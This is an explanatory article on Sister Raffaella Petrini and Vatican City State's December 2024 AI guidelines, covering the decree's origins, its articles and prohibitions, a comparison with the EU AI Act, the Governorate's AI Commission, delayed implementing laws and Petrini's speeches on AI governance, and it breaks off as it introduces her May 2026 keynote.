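# Sister Raffaella Petrini and Vatican City State's guidelines on artificial intelligence

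## Raffaella Petrini, the Governorate and the origin of the decree

Vatican City State's guidelines on artificial intelligence took effect on 1 January 2025. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State, the state's legislature, issued the fifteen articles on 16 December 2024 as the annex to its Decree No. DCCII. Sister Raffaella Petrini, an Italian nun, was then Secretary General of the Governorate, the administration that runs the state's police, museums, health service and post offices. On 1 March 2025 she became President of both the Commission and the Governorate, which made her the person chiefly responsible for carrying out the guidelines.

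People use "the Vatican" for two different things, and the decree belongs to the smaller of them.

### The Holy See and Vatican City State

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church. It consists of the Pope and the Roman Curia, the departments that help him govern Catholics worldwide, and it makes treaties and exchanges ambassadors in its own name. Vatican City State is a territory inside Rome that the Holy See and Italy created through the Lateran Treaty of 11 February 1929. According to The Pillar, a Catholic news site, it covers about 49 hectares and has roughly 700 citizens, about 70% of whom live there.

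Leo XIV's constitution for Vatican City State, *Legge fondamentale dello Stato della Città del Vaticano* (the "Fundamental Law"), issued on 31 July 2026, defines the state's purpose as securing the Holy See's "absolute and visible independence" and its sovereignty in international affairs. The same article keeps the state and its legal order distinct from the Curia. AI rules made by the state's legislature therefore apply to a small administration and its suppliers, and place no duties on, for example, a bishop in Brazil. What a pope says about AI in a speech or an encyclical is teaching for the Church, and becomes state law only if somebody with legislative power enacts it.

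The two do share a head. Under Article 1 of the Fundamental Law the Pope holds all legislative, executive and judicial power in the state. In practice he leaves most of it to others:

- The Pontifical Commission makes the laws, except where the Pope reserves a matter to himself or gives it to another body. Its members are cardinals and others whom he appoints for five years. Laws that the Commission approves go to him before promulgation, and the Commission alone can give a binding interpretation of them.
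- The Governorate exercises the executive power and answers directly to the Pope. Besides the services already mentioned, it looks after the state's buildings, customs and network infrastructure.
- Three levels of court judge cases in the Pope's name. He can take any case away from them and assign it elsewhere.

The President of the Commission is automatically President of the Governorate, so one person leads both the body that makes the rules and the body that has to follow them. The President can issue decrees and ordinances to implement existing law and, in an emergency, decrees with the force of law, which lapse after ninety days unless the Commission converts them. As a check on these powers, the President has to take more important questions to the Pope or the Commission, depending on their weight. The President has almost no role in foreign relations, which the Pope conducts through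 the Secretariat of State, a department of the Holy See. The Governorate signs only the agreements with outside bodies that an enclave needs for its supplies, connections and public services.

These are the 2026 rules. The Commission issued the AI decree under the previous Fundamental Law, which Pope Francis promulgated on 13 May 2023. The basic arrangement was the same in 2024, when Cardinal Fernando Vérgez Alzaga held both presidencies. But the rules on who could hold them were different, which became a problem when Petrini succeeded him.

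### Petrini's career and the law on her office

Petrini, born in Rome in 1969, belongs to the Franciscan Sisters of the Eucharist. Her training is in politics and social science, not in any technical field. Exaudi's *Pope Taps Sr. Raffaella Petrini for Key Vatican Job* reports that she took a degree in political science at LUISS, a university in Rome, and a doctorate at the Pontifical University of Saint Thomas Aquinas, where she went on to lecture on welfare economics and the sociology of economic processes. Between those degrees, she earned a master's in organizational behavior at the University of Hartford in Connecticut. From 2005 to 2021 she worked at the Congregation for the Evangelization of Peoples, the department of the Curia that then oversaw the Church's missions.

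Francis made her Secretary General of the Governorate in November 2021. She was the first woman and the first non-cleric in that post, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Francis names Franciscan sister to No. 2 position in Vatican City*. In January 2025 he said on an Italian television talk show that she would succeed Cardinal Vérgez. Vérgez had to step down on 1 March 2025 because he turned 80 that day, according to Wooden's *Pope appoints religious sister to run Vatican City State*. Petrini took over both presidencies and was the first woman to hold either.

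Petrini still holds these offices in December 2026. Francis's death on 21 April 2025 suspended her authority, along with that of most senior officials in the Curia, and Leo XIV confirmed her on 9 May, the day after his election. The Pillar described her as in office when the new Fundamental Law came out at the end of July 2026. The post's five-year term would run until early 2030.

For most of her first year, though, the written law did not allow for her as president. The 2023 text described the Commission as composed of "Cardinals, including the President, and of other members". A nun could therefore be a member, but on a plain reading she could not preside. (The Pillar's account of the old rule, that only cardinals could be members, does not fit this wording.) Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV issues new constitution for Vatican City State* (2026) records that her appointment "was considered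 legally irregular". It is unclear how much this mattered, since the Pope who appointed her held full legislative power and could have changed the rule at any time.

Leo XIV (2025) fixed this in *Apostolic Letter issued “Motu Proprio” of the Supreme Pontiff Leo XIV*, a legal act that a pope issues on his own initiative, by replacing the first paragraph of Article 8 with a version that moves a few words. The Commission now consists of "Cardinals and other members, including the President", in the wording of Limbu's *Pope issues ‘motu proprio’ to solve Sister Petrini’s irregular presidency*. Because "including the President" now comes at the end of the list, the President can come from either group. Leo signed the letter on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on publication two days later. He didn't mention Petrini or women in it, but cited the principle of shared responsibility in the Church's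 government and the wish to "consolidate certain solutions" that had developed in response to more complex needs of governance. Petrini's appointment is probably one of those solutions.

The Fundamental Law of 31 July 2026 carried this wording over and replaced the 2023 law entirely. The Holy See Press Office's *Explanatory Note on the Fundamental Law of Vatican City State* lists the clarification of the duties of the President and the Secretary General among its main changes. Most of that clarification is in Article 16, which is new. Under it the President:

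- governs the state and oversees the carrying out of laws and other rules;
- issues the directives that the state's general organization requires;
- sets policy for the administration and its staff, and coordinates the Governorate's various bodies;
- may delegate some executive functions to the Secretary General.

Article 17 covers the Secretary General, whom the Pope appoints for five years on the President's proposal. The Secretary General assists the President, carries out the President's directives and stands in when the President is absent, but cannot then issue laws or other rules. If Petrini is away, the longest-serving cardinal on the Commission chairs it. Archbishop Emilio Nappa and the lawyer Giuseppe Puglisi-Alibrandi currently share the post of Secretary General. The Pillar quotes a Vatican News report that interprets the new law as allowing more than one Secretary General.

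Petrini's responsibility for the AI guidelines now has an explicit legal basis. The guidelines are general principles, and the Governorate promised from the start that more detailed laws and regulations would follow. Petrini chairs the legislature that would pass those laws, and Article 16 makes her responsible for ensuring that the administration obeys them.

### How the decree came about

When the Governorate of Vatican City State announced its AI guidelines, it described them as a response to an appeal by Pope Francis. On 14 June 2024, Francis addressed a session on AI at the G7 summit in Borgo Egnazia, in Puglia, Italy. He called AI an "exciting and fearsome tool" and appealed for sound policies to steer it towards the common good. The Governorate said the guidelines were its first regulation of AI and called them a "compass" for future legislation.

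That is the institution's own account of its motives, given in a press notice, and a pope's administration would naturally cite his wishes. The dates are consistent with it, since the decree came six months after the speech. But the decree does not mention the G7 address. The preamble to the Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) cites only one encyclical, *Laudato Si'*, Francis's 2015 letter on the environment. Nearly all the other documents it cites are ordinary state legislation on subjects such as cultural heritage, copyright and public contracts. They include a general regulation on personal data dated 30 April 2024, so the state was already making rules about data some weeks before Francis spoke in Puglia. There is no record of when work on the AI guidelines began.

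The Commission then gave its reasons, the first being that science and technology are a product of human creativity, understood as a gift of God, and have remedied countless ills that afflicted and limited human beings. Francis said something similar in his G7 address, where he described science and technology as "extraordinary products" of human creative potential and that potential as a gift from God. But the idea is common in papal writing, so the similarity is weak evidence that the drafters drew on the speech.

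The Commission's second reason, more striking in a legal text, is that technical and scientific progress can at the same time be "a risk to survival and a danger to the common good". The phrase is weak evidence that the Commission had human extinction from AI in mind, because the sentence is about technical progress in general and doesn't specify whose survival is at risk or how AI might threaten it. The phrase is also in the preamble, which creates no duties. In the articles that do create them, "risk" has a much narrower meaning, tied to harmful uses of data.

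The third reason is that the Governorate had noted how widely people were using AI and how the technology was developing, and had judged it necessary to lay down general principles "to guarantee ethics in the orientation of choices". By this account, the executive wanted the rules and the legislature enacted them. In Vatican City State the same President heads both bodies, and Vérgez signed the decree in that office. The Commission ordered the text posted on the Governorate's website, on the door of its offices, in the San Damaso courtyard and in the state's post offices.

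Much less is known about Petrini's part. She was the Governorate's second-ranking official at the time, and Tridente (2025), in *Vatican also has guidelines on artificial intelligence*, reported that the decree carries her signature as Secretary General next to the cardinal's. That report is the only direct evidence connecting her with the text. A copy of the decree in circulation has Vérgez's name above the word "President", but the title "Secretary General" below it has no name. The omission may only reflect how someone prepared the copy, and there is no particular reason to doubt Tridente. But her signature would show that she took part in issuing the decree, not that she wrote it. Under the 2026 law, the Secretary General keeps the state seal and affixes it to official acts. If the duty was the same in 2024, Petrini would have had a formal reason to sign whether or not she helped draft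 the decree.

The 2026 law also gives some idea of who usually does the drafting. The Commission draws on the Counsellors of State (legal advisers whom the Pope appoints), the Governorate's Legal Office or other experts, and the Secretary General attends its meetings as an adviser. If the same procedure applied in December 2024, lawyers most likely wrote the guidelines and Petrini had a chance to comment on them, but this is a guess based on later rules of procedure. She had already dealt with the subject by then. In October 2024 she led the Vatican delegation to a world assembly on telecommunication standards in New Delhi, which the Governorate reported under the headline "Ethical Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence".

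The Governorate has never named an author of the guidelines. Its announcement attributed them to "a shared effort". *The Principles behind the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, a follow-up article the Governorate published two weeks after they took effect, discussed the ideas behind them without naming anyone who drafted them. In *From the Heart of the State* (2025), an issue of the Governorate's newsletter devoted to AI, its director of telecommunications and information systems, Antonino Intersimone, credited "deep and shared work". Petrini's introduction to the same issue quoted the G7 address but did not mention the guidelines. There is not enough evidence to call her their author or architect.

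Her formal powers over the guidelines are better documented. Article 14 provides for a commission on AI within the Governorate, which the Secretary General chairs and whose members the President appoints. When the guidelines took effect, Petrini was Secretary General and therefore due to chair the commission. Two months later she was President, responsible for appointing its members instead.

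## What the guidelines permit and forbid

The guidelines apply to the administration that Petrini heads, to the state's courts and to outside firms working for the Governorate. Under Article 1 they take effect inside Vatican City State. They also reach the extraterritorial areas (Holy See properties on Italian soil that Articles 15 and 16 of the Lateran Treaty cover), but there only for what the Governorate itself does. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State listed those who have to follow them:

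- the Governorate's operating bodies, which run its services, and its scientific bodies;
- the courts of Vatican City State;
- the Governorate's staff;
- businesses, suppliers, bidders for public contracts and temporary professional consultants.

The guidelines do not list the Roman Curia, dioceses, Catholic universities or tourists among those they cover. A department of the Curia could adopt a chatbot without consulting the guidelines, though they would still apply to any Governorate technicians who installed it. The guidelines do not exempt research or testing.

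### Definitions and principles

Article 2 defines artificial intelligence as computational systems and models that can use automated processes to analyze data, learn from them, make decisions and carry out tasks that would normally require human intelligence. The guidelines separately define an "AI system", and that definition is close to the one in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* quotes. Both describe a system that works with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment, which is broad enough to include a chatbot or a program that forecasts crowds in the museums.

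The guidelines define risk much more narrowly, as a use of data in an AI system or model that creates a "high probability" of harm. The definition leaves out severity, so an unlikely disaster would not count as a risk. This matters less because the word rarely appears again. It comes up in a rule on checking medical systems and in the duties of the Governorate's AI Commission, which must report risks to the state's governing bodies.

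The principles in Article 3 require everyone on the list to respect human dignity and the common good, and to act with ethical responsibility, transparency and proportionality. They must also check how systems handle data, so that the results are correct, reliable and appropriate. The systems must protect the state's security and people's personal data, avoid discrimination, make economic sense and respect "Creation", meaning the natural world. The operating bodies, scientific bodies and courts, but not contractors, must also preserve human autonomy and decision-making power, and make sure that AI does not harm the Pope's pastoral mission, the integrity of the Catholic Church or the Governorate's institutional work.

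### The seven prohibitions

Article 4 bans the use of an AI system that:

- (a) draws general inferences "of an anthropological order" with discriminatory effects on a person;
- (b) uses subliminal manipulation capable of causing physical or psychological harm to a person or group;
- (c) shuts people with disabilities out of AI and its functions;
- (d) creates social inequalities through its processing of data, degrading human dignity and violating fundamental human principles;
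- (e) is liable to compromise the security of the state and the extraterritorial areas and the maintenance of public order, and to encourage crime;
- (f) has purposes that conflict with the Pope's mission, the integrity of the Church or the Governorate's institutional work;
- (g) conflicts with the provisions of the guidelines.

Several of these would be hard to apply. The guidelines don't define an "anthropological" inference. The phrase probably covers systems that infer what some kind of person is like, for instance from ethnicity or facial features, and treat individuals worse as a result. Read literally, (e) applies only to systems that both threaten security and encourage crime, which the drafters probably didn't intend. And (f) has no criteria, so officials could use it against almost any project they disliked.

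The last ban, (g), is the broadest. Santoro (2025), in *Chiesa cattolica e intelligenza artificiale*, describes the prohibitions as carrying out the principles of Article 3, and (g) does so completely by banning any use of AI that breaks any principle or any rule in the other articles. If the museums publish an AI-written caption without the required label, that is a prohibited use, in the same legal category as subliminal manipulation. Read strictly, (g) also prohibits a chatbot that wastes money, because economic sustainability is one of the principles. With a ban this broad, the list does not help officials tell a grave breach from a trivial one.

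### Rules for each field

Articles 5 to 12 cover particular kinds of work. Under most of them, the Governorate of Vatican City State "may" use AI for some purpose, subject to conditions. Only the courts have a closed list of permitted uses, although the Governorate wrote in January 2025 that AI must "be limited to specific areas, such as the organization of legal work and research".

**Data and information (Article 5).** AI that handles personal data must comply with the state's data protection regulation of April 2024. It must not undermine truthfulness, freedom of expression, impartiality or completeness. No one may use it with the aim of discriminating, offending human dignity or damaging the image of the state and the Church. Protecting free expression could easily conflict with protecting the Church's image, for example over a critical but accurate text, and the article has no rule for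 deciding between them. The same provisions cover biometric data, such as facial images and fingerprints, "insofar as compatible". There is no outright ban on facial recognition.

Article 6, on health care, allows the health directorate to introduce AI that improves care or public hygiene. The directorate must tell patients about the systems it uses, periodically check and update those systems and their data, and not restrict doctors' judgment. This article is the most concrete of the rules for specific fields, and the only one that explicitly requires informing the people affected.

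Article 7 requires the label "IA", for *intelligenza artificiale*, on text, music, photographs, audiovisual and radio material, and visual art made or reproduced with AI. The article sets no minimum amount of AI use, so it is unclear whether a press release needs the label if an official only ran it through an AI grammar checker. Content must also respect copyright law and the honor, reputation, decorum and prestige of the Pope, the Church and the state.

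The same article gives the Governorate the exclusive economic rights to content created with AI inside the state and the extraterritorial areas, and the exclusive right to be named as its author. Read alone, the article would cover a tourist's AI-edited photograph of St Peter's Square, or an illustration that a Curia office generated in Vatican City. But under Article 1, the guidelines bind neither tourists nor the Curia. The more plausible reading is that the Governorate owns only what its own staff and contractors make, though the drafters did not state this.

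Under Article 8, the museums directorate may use AI to conserve, manage and promote the collections and to help the public enjoy them, as long as this does not harm the works. Restorers using AI must follow internationally recognized methods and the directorate's technical direction. Anyone using AI to reproduce or commercially exploit the works must also follow Article 7 and a 2001 law on cultural heritage.

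**Infrastructure (Article 9).** AI may be used to make building works and services more economically and environmentally sustainable. It may not restrict the judgment of the people in charge of the work, and the technical data it processes must not endanger security.

**Administration (Article 10).** Offices may use AI in a supporting role to simplify and shorten procedures and to improve performance. A person keeps the power to decide and is "solely responsible" for any measure or procedure in which an office used AI. The administration must produce an impact report before introducing a system and another six months after the measure takes effect.

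These reports may be narrower in scope than their descriptions suggest. The earlier one is an "analysis of the impact of regulation", the usual Italian term for an appraisal of new rules, and the later one is an evaluation of effects "on the Vatican legal order". Neither has to cover how the system treats the people whose cases it handles, though a conscientious author could include that.

**Personnel (Article 11).** The Governorate may use AI for staff training, workplace safety and workers' health. The article also sets conditions for using AI in recruitment, illustrated in the example below.

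**Courts (Article 12).** The courts may use AI only to organize and simplify their work and to search case law and legal scholarship. Only a magistrate may interpret the law, weigh facts and evidence, or adopt any measure. A judge could use AI to find earlier rulings on a contract dispute, but not to decide which witness was more credible.

Article 13 leaves security and cybersecurity to a separate regulation. The general principles and bans would still apply to the state's police, but the guidelines do not cover, for example, when officers may run facial recognition on camera footage.

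The guidelines' articles leave decisions in health care, infrastructure, administration, personnel and the courts to people. They do not stop the Governorate from automating a clerk's tasks, although Article 10 says that AI should make the most of employees' skills. The articles are more modest than the Governorate's announcement, which said that "technological innovation cannot and should never overtake or replace human beings". Catholic News Service's *Vatican City State puts AI guidelines in place* opened with that line.

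### An example: ranking job applicants

Article 11 of the guidelines expressly provides for testing and using AI in staff selection. In principle, the Governorate could therefore buy software to read, score and rank the CVs of 300 applicants for museum custodian jobs.

The Governorate would first ask the AI Commission for its opinion. If hiring counts as an administrative procedure, which seems likely, it would also need the impact reports. Once the tool was running, Article 11 would require transparency and the prevention of discrimination and offenses against dignity, and Article 3 would require both the Governorate and its supplier to check that the results were correct and reliable.

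Andrea Tripoli, a member of the AI Commission, discussed a similar case in the newsletter of the Governorate of Vatican City State and described two ways such a tool could go wrong. It might miss a candidate's degree because of a poor scan, or it might learn from past hiring decisions to prefer the kind of person the employer used to choose. As an example of the second, he cited a screening system that Amazon abandoned because it had learned to penalize women from the company's record of hiring mostly men for technical jobs.

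Under the guidelines, the missed degree would breach the duty in Article 3 to ensure correct results. The learned bias would breach Article 11 and probably ban (d), on creating inequalities. If the tool had drawn general conclusions about a group, such as people from a particular country, ban (a) might apply too. Ban (g) would prohibit the use in each of these cases.

The decision belongs to the officials in charge of personnel, whose power the tool must not limit. Intersimone, the Governorate's telecommunications director, summarized the rule in the same newsletter: "Technology proposes; human beings decide." But if an official reads only the top twenty applications, the software has in effect rejected the other 280, even though a person formally chose the new custodians. On any meaningful reading of "limit," Article 11 should rule this out, but it doesn't require the official to look further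 down the list or to record why they followed the ranking.

A rejected job applicant's strongest ground for objecting is Article 5, which entitles people to clear information and lets them oppose incorrect processing of their personal data, so the candidate with the missing degree has a good case. An applicant could also object to discrimination or the lack of a real human decision. Objecting that the use of AI was kept secret is less certain to succeed. Intersimone wrote that people must know when AI is influencing decisions about them, but the articles state that duty explicitly only for patients. For job applicants, it has to be inferred from the general requirement of transparency.

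The applicant would have more difficulty finding somewhere to take the objection. The guidelines specify no complaints body, deadline or remedy, and give no right to an explanation of the ranking. The applicant might find a remedy in the data protection regulation, which Articles 5 and 11 incorporate, or in the ordinary courts.

### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the natural comparison because its definitions closely match those in the guidelines, though Vatican City State is not in the EU and the Act is not part of its law. According to the European Commission, the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans the most dangerous practices, puts strict obligations on "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and adds no rules for the rest.

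Since the Vatican decree, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has added bans on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans are due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The European Commission counts them as one practice, which brings the EU's list of banned practices to nine.

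The EU's bans overlap only partly with Article 4. Both sets of rules ban harmful manipulation. The EU's bans on social scoring and on using biometric data to deduce protected characteristics cover some of the same ground as (a) and (d), but more precisely. The guidelines have no specific counterpart to the EU bans on scraping facial images, on emotion recognition at work, on predicting individual crimes, on live biometric identification by police in public places, or on the intimate images just mentioned. Any of these would probably break one of the guidelines' general principles, but a Vatican office would have to work that out for itself. The EU's nine bans do not include the guidelines' ban on shutting out people with disabilities.

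The Vatican is stricter than the EU on courts. The EU treats AI that helps prepare rulings as high-risk, so courts may use it if the system meets the requirements. Article 12 of the Vatican guidelines allows magistrates to use AI only for organization and research. The Vatican's "IA" label also covers more than the EU's visible labels, which are for deepfakes and for text informing the public on matters of public interest.

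EU law offers job applicants more protection than the Vatican guidelines, but it will take effect later. The Act classifies CV-sorting software as high-risk, so its makers will need risk assessments, good-quality data, activity logs and human oversight from 2 December 2027. The Vatican rule that a person must decide has been in force since January 2025. The Act's text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, also gives applicants in the EU a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. That right depends on the high-risk category, so it is unclear how useful it will be before the end of 2027.

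The Vatican guidelines differ most from the EU's AI Act in enforcement, because they contain no penalties. In the EU, a banned practice can bring a fine of up to €35 million, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to activeMind.legal. The EU's own institutions are a fairer comparison for a public administration, and the law firm CMS says they face fines of at most €1.5 million for banned practices and €750,000 for other breaches. An employee who broke the Vatican guidelines could presumably face discipline under staff rules, and a supplier could lose a contract, but those consequences would have to come from other laws or from the implementing legislation that Article 15 calls for.

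### Claims about the guidelines

Interaksyon's *A look at Vatican City's new artificial intelligence law* reported that the guidelines draw inspiration from the EU regulation, "emphasizing a risk-based approach". The EU influence is plausible, since the definitions of an AI system are too similar for coincidence, although the decree does not cite the regulation. But only the EU law takes a risk-based approach. The Vatican guidelines have no risk tiers, and their obligations depend on which office is using AI and for what, not on how dangerous the system is. For example, a photo-captioning tool and a diagnostic system fall under different articles because one belongs to the museums and the other to the health service.

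*La inteligencia artificial en el estado de la Ciudad del Vaticano* (Nicolás Sans, Zamora García and Fernández Tamames, 2025), an article in a Spanish canon law journal, gives the most enthusiastic legal assessment. It calls the decree a pioneering legal norm and credits it with a doctrinal coherence and stability that secular rules lack. The article is partly right. The Vatican does ban any AI whose purposes conflict with the Church's mission, which no secular law would do, and human judgment is central to the decree.

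But much of the detail in Nicolás Sans and colleagues' account does not match the decree. They cite the prohibitions as "Chapter III, art. 15", but these are in Chapter I, Article 4, and Article 15 is a single sentence about implementing laws. They write that the decree guarantees the traceability of AI content, but it requires only a label. They list precaution among its principles, but it is not one of them. They say it covers activities connected with the Holy See, but Article 1 covers only the Governorate's. They also call it the only regulation to ban both anthropological inferences and subliminal manipulation, though they say a few pages earlier that the EU bans subliminal manipulation too. Their praise is therefore poor evidence of how the decree works as law, though it may fairly describe what they would like such a law to contain.

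The guidelines could take effect about two weeks after they were signed because they are general principles, with no technical standards for anyone to meet. The EU is phasing in its AI Act over years. It explained in the 2026 regulation that legislators had postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. Admirers of the guidelines also praise the Vatican for moving faster than the EU, but this gives the Vatican too much credit.

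## What Petrini has done and said about AI

Petrini's main recorded act on AI as President was to appoint the AI Commission, which is supposed to turn the guidelines into detailed rules. She did this within three weeks of taking office, as the Governorate of Vatican City State had reported it on its website by 21 March 2025. Since then, her visible work on AI has mostly been giving speeches, including two at United Nations meetings in Geneva. It is much harder to find out what the AI Commission has produced.

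### The AI Commission

Article 14 of the guidelines sets up the AI Commission. The Governorate of Vatican City State's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence* and a later article in its newsletter describe four tasks:

- drafting the laws and regulations that implement the guidelines;
- giving opinions on proposals to test or introduce AI systems;
- monitoring the use of AI and reporting potential risks;
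- writing a report every six months on the impact of AI on the state.

The five members are officials from the Legal Office, the telecommunications directorate, and the directorate for security and civil protection, which includes the state's police and fire brigade. They serve for three years, after which Petrini can renew or replace them. The announcement did not name them, but other Governorate publications identify two: Andrea Tripoli, who wrote about biased hiring software, and Davide Giordano of the telecommunications directorate.

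The Secretary General chairs the AI Commission, apparently in addition to its five members. But there have been two Secretaries General since the day Petrini became President. Catholic News World (2025) reported that Francis amended the state's laws when he appointed them, and that he left Petrini to divide their duties. So she presumably chose which of them chairs the commission, though it is unclear whom she chose.

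The lawyers, engineers and police officers on the AI Commission are a sensible group to draft rules, but they are less well placed to oversee the administration because they work for it. The telecommunications directorate runs many of the systems the commission would have to assess, and the security directorate has an interest in how strict the separate security regulation turns out to be. The chair is Petrini's deputy. No member comes from outside the Governorate, and none comes from the museums, the health service or the personnel office, although the guidelines have an article for each of those fields.

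Some of this is hard to avoid in a state with about 700 citizens, but the Governorate had access to outside experts. Father Paolo Benanti, for example, teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome and was appointed to the UN's advisory body on AI in 2023.

The only description of the AI Commission at work is in an article in the newsletter that the Governorate of Vatican City State devoted to AI. According to the article, the commission "has already convened" and is carrying out "the first operational steps", which the author does not specify. The article is signed "D. G.", presumably Davide Giordano, a member describing his own commission. The issue is dated July–September 2025 but quotes a papal speech of 5 December, so the Governorate was still reporting only these first steps some nine months after the members were appointed.

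### The implementing laws

Article 15 gave the state twelve months to adopt implementing laws and regulations, so they were due by 1 January 2026. Catholic News Service reported the same timetable, citing the press notice from the Governorate of Vatican City State. In mid-January 2025 the Governorate wrote that it was still "awaiting the laws and regulations".

No implementing law, half-yearly report or security regulation appears in the places where it would be expected. Under Francis's *Decreto del Sommo Pontefice Francesco relativo alla pubblicazione di provvedimenti normativi* (2024), all state rules count as published once officials have posted them at several set places in Vatican City and on the state's website, which lists legislation by subject. The first page of the general list kept by the Governorate of Vatican City State includes the Fundamental Law of 31 July 2026, but its only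 entry on AI is the AI decree itself. The Governorate's list of criminal and administrative rules, as it stood in April 2026, contained nothing on AI, so the security regulation was not there either. The Governorate announced neither an implementing law nor a half-yearly report in the AI news items it displayed in September 2026.

None of this proves that the laws don't exist. The general list can't be treated as complete, because it includes acts numbered X, XIX and XXIII in what looks like a single series, without those in between. The missing acts may be on other lists or may have nothing to do with AI. The AI Commission should have written about three half-yearly reports by now if it has kept to its schedule, but these could easily be internal documents. The Governorate might also have reasons not to publish security rules.

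Still, the Governorate publicized both the guidelines and the appointments, and it would probably have publicized a finished law too. The deadline most likely passed without one.

Petrini could have dealt with part of this herself, because the President can issue decrees that implement existing law. The general list includes two such decrees on public contracts, covering matters like the appointment of the panel that judges bids. Their numbering places both after a law of August 2025, so they date from her presidency. Her office has not issued similarly detailed implementing rules on AI, as far as the public record shows.

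The delay matters because the guidelines are so general. Without further rules, officials can consult only the articles to find out what an impact report should contain, and rejected job applicants still have no designated body to complain to.

### Training, unauthorized tools and local models

The Governorate's practical work on AI is better documented, though almost all of the evidence comes from the Governorate itself. The Governorate reported in its newsletter that it had been running AI courses for staff for "more than a year", which puts their start at or before the end of 2024, around the time of the decree. The basic course teaches terminology and typical uses. In the more advanced courses, staff try out several language models (the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and learn to choose one for a given task. The courses also cover the history of AI and its limits. The Governorate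 doesn't say in the newsletter how many employees have taken the courses or whether they are compulsory.

One reason for the training is "shadow AI", the newsletter's term for AI tools that staff use without authorization. For example, a clerk might paste a confidential letter into a free chatbot to translate it. Governorate staff heard the same warning in March 2026 at a seminar in Rome for employees of the Holy See and the state. Bishop Paul Tighe of the Curia's culture and education department told them to resist the temptation to share every kind of data with these systems, according to the Governorate of Vatican City State's *Seminar of the Labor Office of the Apostolic See (ULSA)* (2026). Neither account mentions a leak, so it is unclear whether the Governorate has had a problem or wants to prevent one.

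The more ambitious idea is for the state to run its own AI. The newsletter calls it "unacceptable" for sensitive state data to sit on servers that foreign private companies control, so the Governorate "intends to evaluate and adopt" AI systems on its own hardware. This statement of intent includes no budget, date or choice of model.

In the same issue, Domenico Vetere, deputy head of the Governorate's internet services, recommended taking an existing model and training it further on an institution's own documents, so that it learns the local rules and vocabulary. He named Meta's Llama as a model that organizations can install on their own servers. He warned that the training works only if somebody first removes obsolete versions of the documents, resolves contradictions, and decides who may add new ones.

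Vetere's argument about control is sound, because a state that depends on an outside provider is exposed to that provider's price changes, outages and government. He overstated the privacy problem when he wrote that data given to a public model will help to train it even where privacy clauses exist. The large providers' business contracts generally rule this out. He also wrote that a custom model remains the organization's property forever, but a model built on Llama would still depend on Meta's license. Article 3 separately requires correct answers, and running a model locally does nothing to ensure them.

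### Speeches on international rules, 2024–2025

Petrini's earliest known speech on AI was on 28 May 2024, when, as Secretary General, she addressed ministers in Geneva at a forum of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. She told them that a framework of governance for AI, drawn up by experts from different fields, was "urgently needed". The Governorate of Vatican City State published the text in *May Artificial Intelligence continue to develop* (2024). She made this case 17 days before Francis's G7 address, which the Governorate later credited as the prompt for its guidelines.

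Petrini argued that the effects of AI depend less on its technical design than on the goals and interests of the people who own, develop and use it. She said those people must act responsibly and respect, among other things, privacy, due process and democratic principles. But she thought personal commitment was not enough unless governments worked together to support it, so she brought up an earlier proposal for an International Agency on Artificial Intelligence. She also asked for education in how to use the technology.

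In a footnote, Petrini traced the idea for the agency to a paper that the Holy See submitted to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Given that source, military AI was probably the original concern. She said the agency's job would be to develop "a normative and operational framework regarding the peaceful use of Artificial Intelligence". She did not say whether the agency could inspect anybody, or what would happen to a country that refused to join.

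She repeated the proposal in New Delhi on 14 October 2024, two months before the decree. Most of that address, which appears in the Governorate of Vatican City State's *Vatican Delegation at the ITU Global Standard Symposium (GSS-24)* (2024), was about how developers build AI. She called the data and the criteria they use to train a model "crucial factors" in whether it respects fundamental rights and works reliably. This is the closest she has come to discussing the technology itself. She asked governments to agree on policies to guide development according to safety standards and ethical principles, but did not name a particular standard.

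In July 2025, by then President, she spoke at another ITU meeting in Geneva. The Governorate of Vatican City State's *The President of the Governorate at the Ministerial Roundtable* (2025) has the full text. She mainly warned that digital technologies, if misused, could "foment conflict and increase inequality", above all for people already in need. She offered the staff courses and the guidelines as examples of what a government can do, and called for "broader and shared regulation" internationally. She did not mention the agency, but the speech was short, so this is weak evidence that anyone has dropped the proposal.

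She described the guidelines generously, telling the ministers that they provide a framework for technological advancement while "ensuring a fair and sustainable distribution of the benefits" of AI. The closest provision in the articles bans AI that creates social inequalities, but it includes no mechanism for distributing benefits. She also left out that the implementing laws were due within six months.

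Petrini spoke about friendship, not AI, at Gonzaga University in Spokane, Washington, on 26 September 2025, though the address sometimes comes up in connection with AI. In the text in the Governorate of Vatican City State's *Sr. Raffaella Petrini attended the inauguration of Katia Passerini* (2025), her only remark close to the subject is that students can connect in person as well as digitally.

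Petrini's introduction to the AI issue of the newsletter is her only known piece on the subject written for readers rather than listeners. In it she described two common reactions to AI, enthusiasm and fear, and argued that people must manage the technology and not "passively" endure it. She also quoted Francis's remark that even programmers struggle to understand how their algorithms reach their results, a problem she does not raise in her speeches. She worried that people who forget this will reduce the world to what numbers can express. Her concern is reasonable, but she did not ask developers or governments to do anything about it, such as test a system before an office relies on it. The stated purpose was to help readers reflect.

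### The keynote on AI and work

On 5 May 2026 Petrini gave a keynote at the Pontifical Gregorian University, at an event organized by the US Embassy to the Holy See on AI and the future of work. The programme in the Berkley Center's *AI and the Future of Work* allotted her twenty minutes. The fullest account is a Vatican News report, which Nhip Cau Tam Giao reposted as *Sr. Petrini* (2026).

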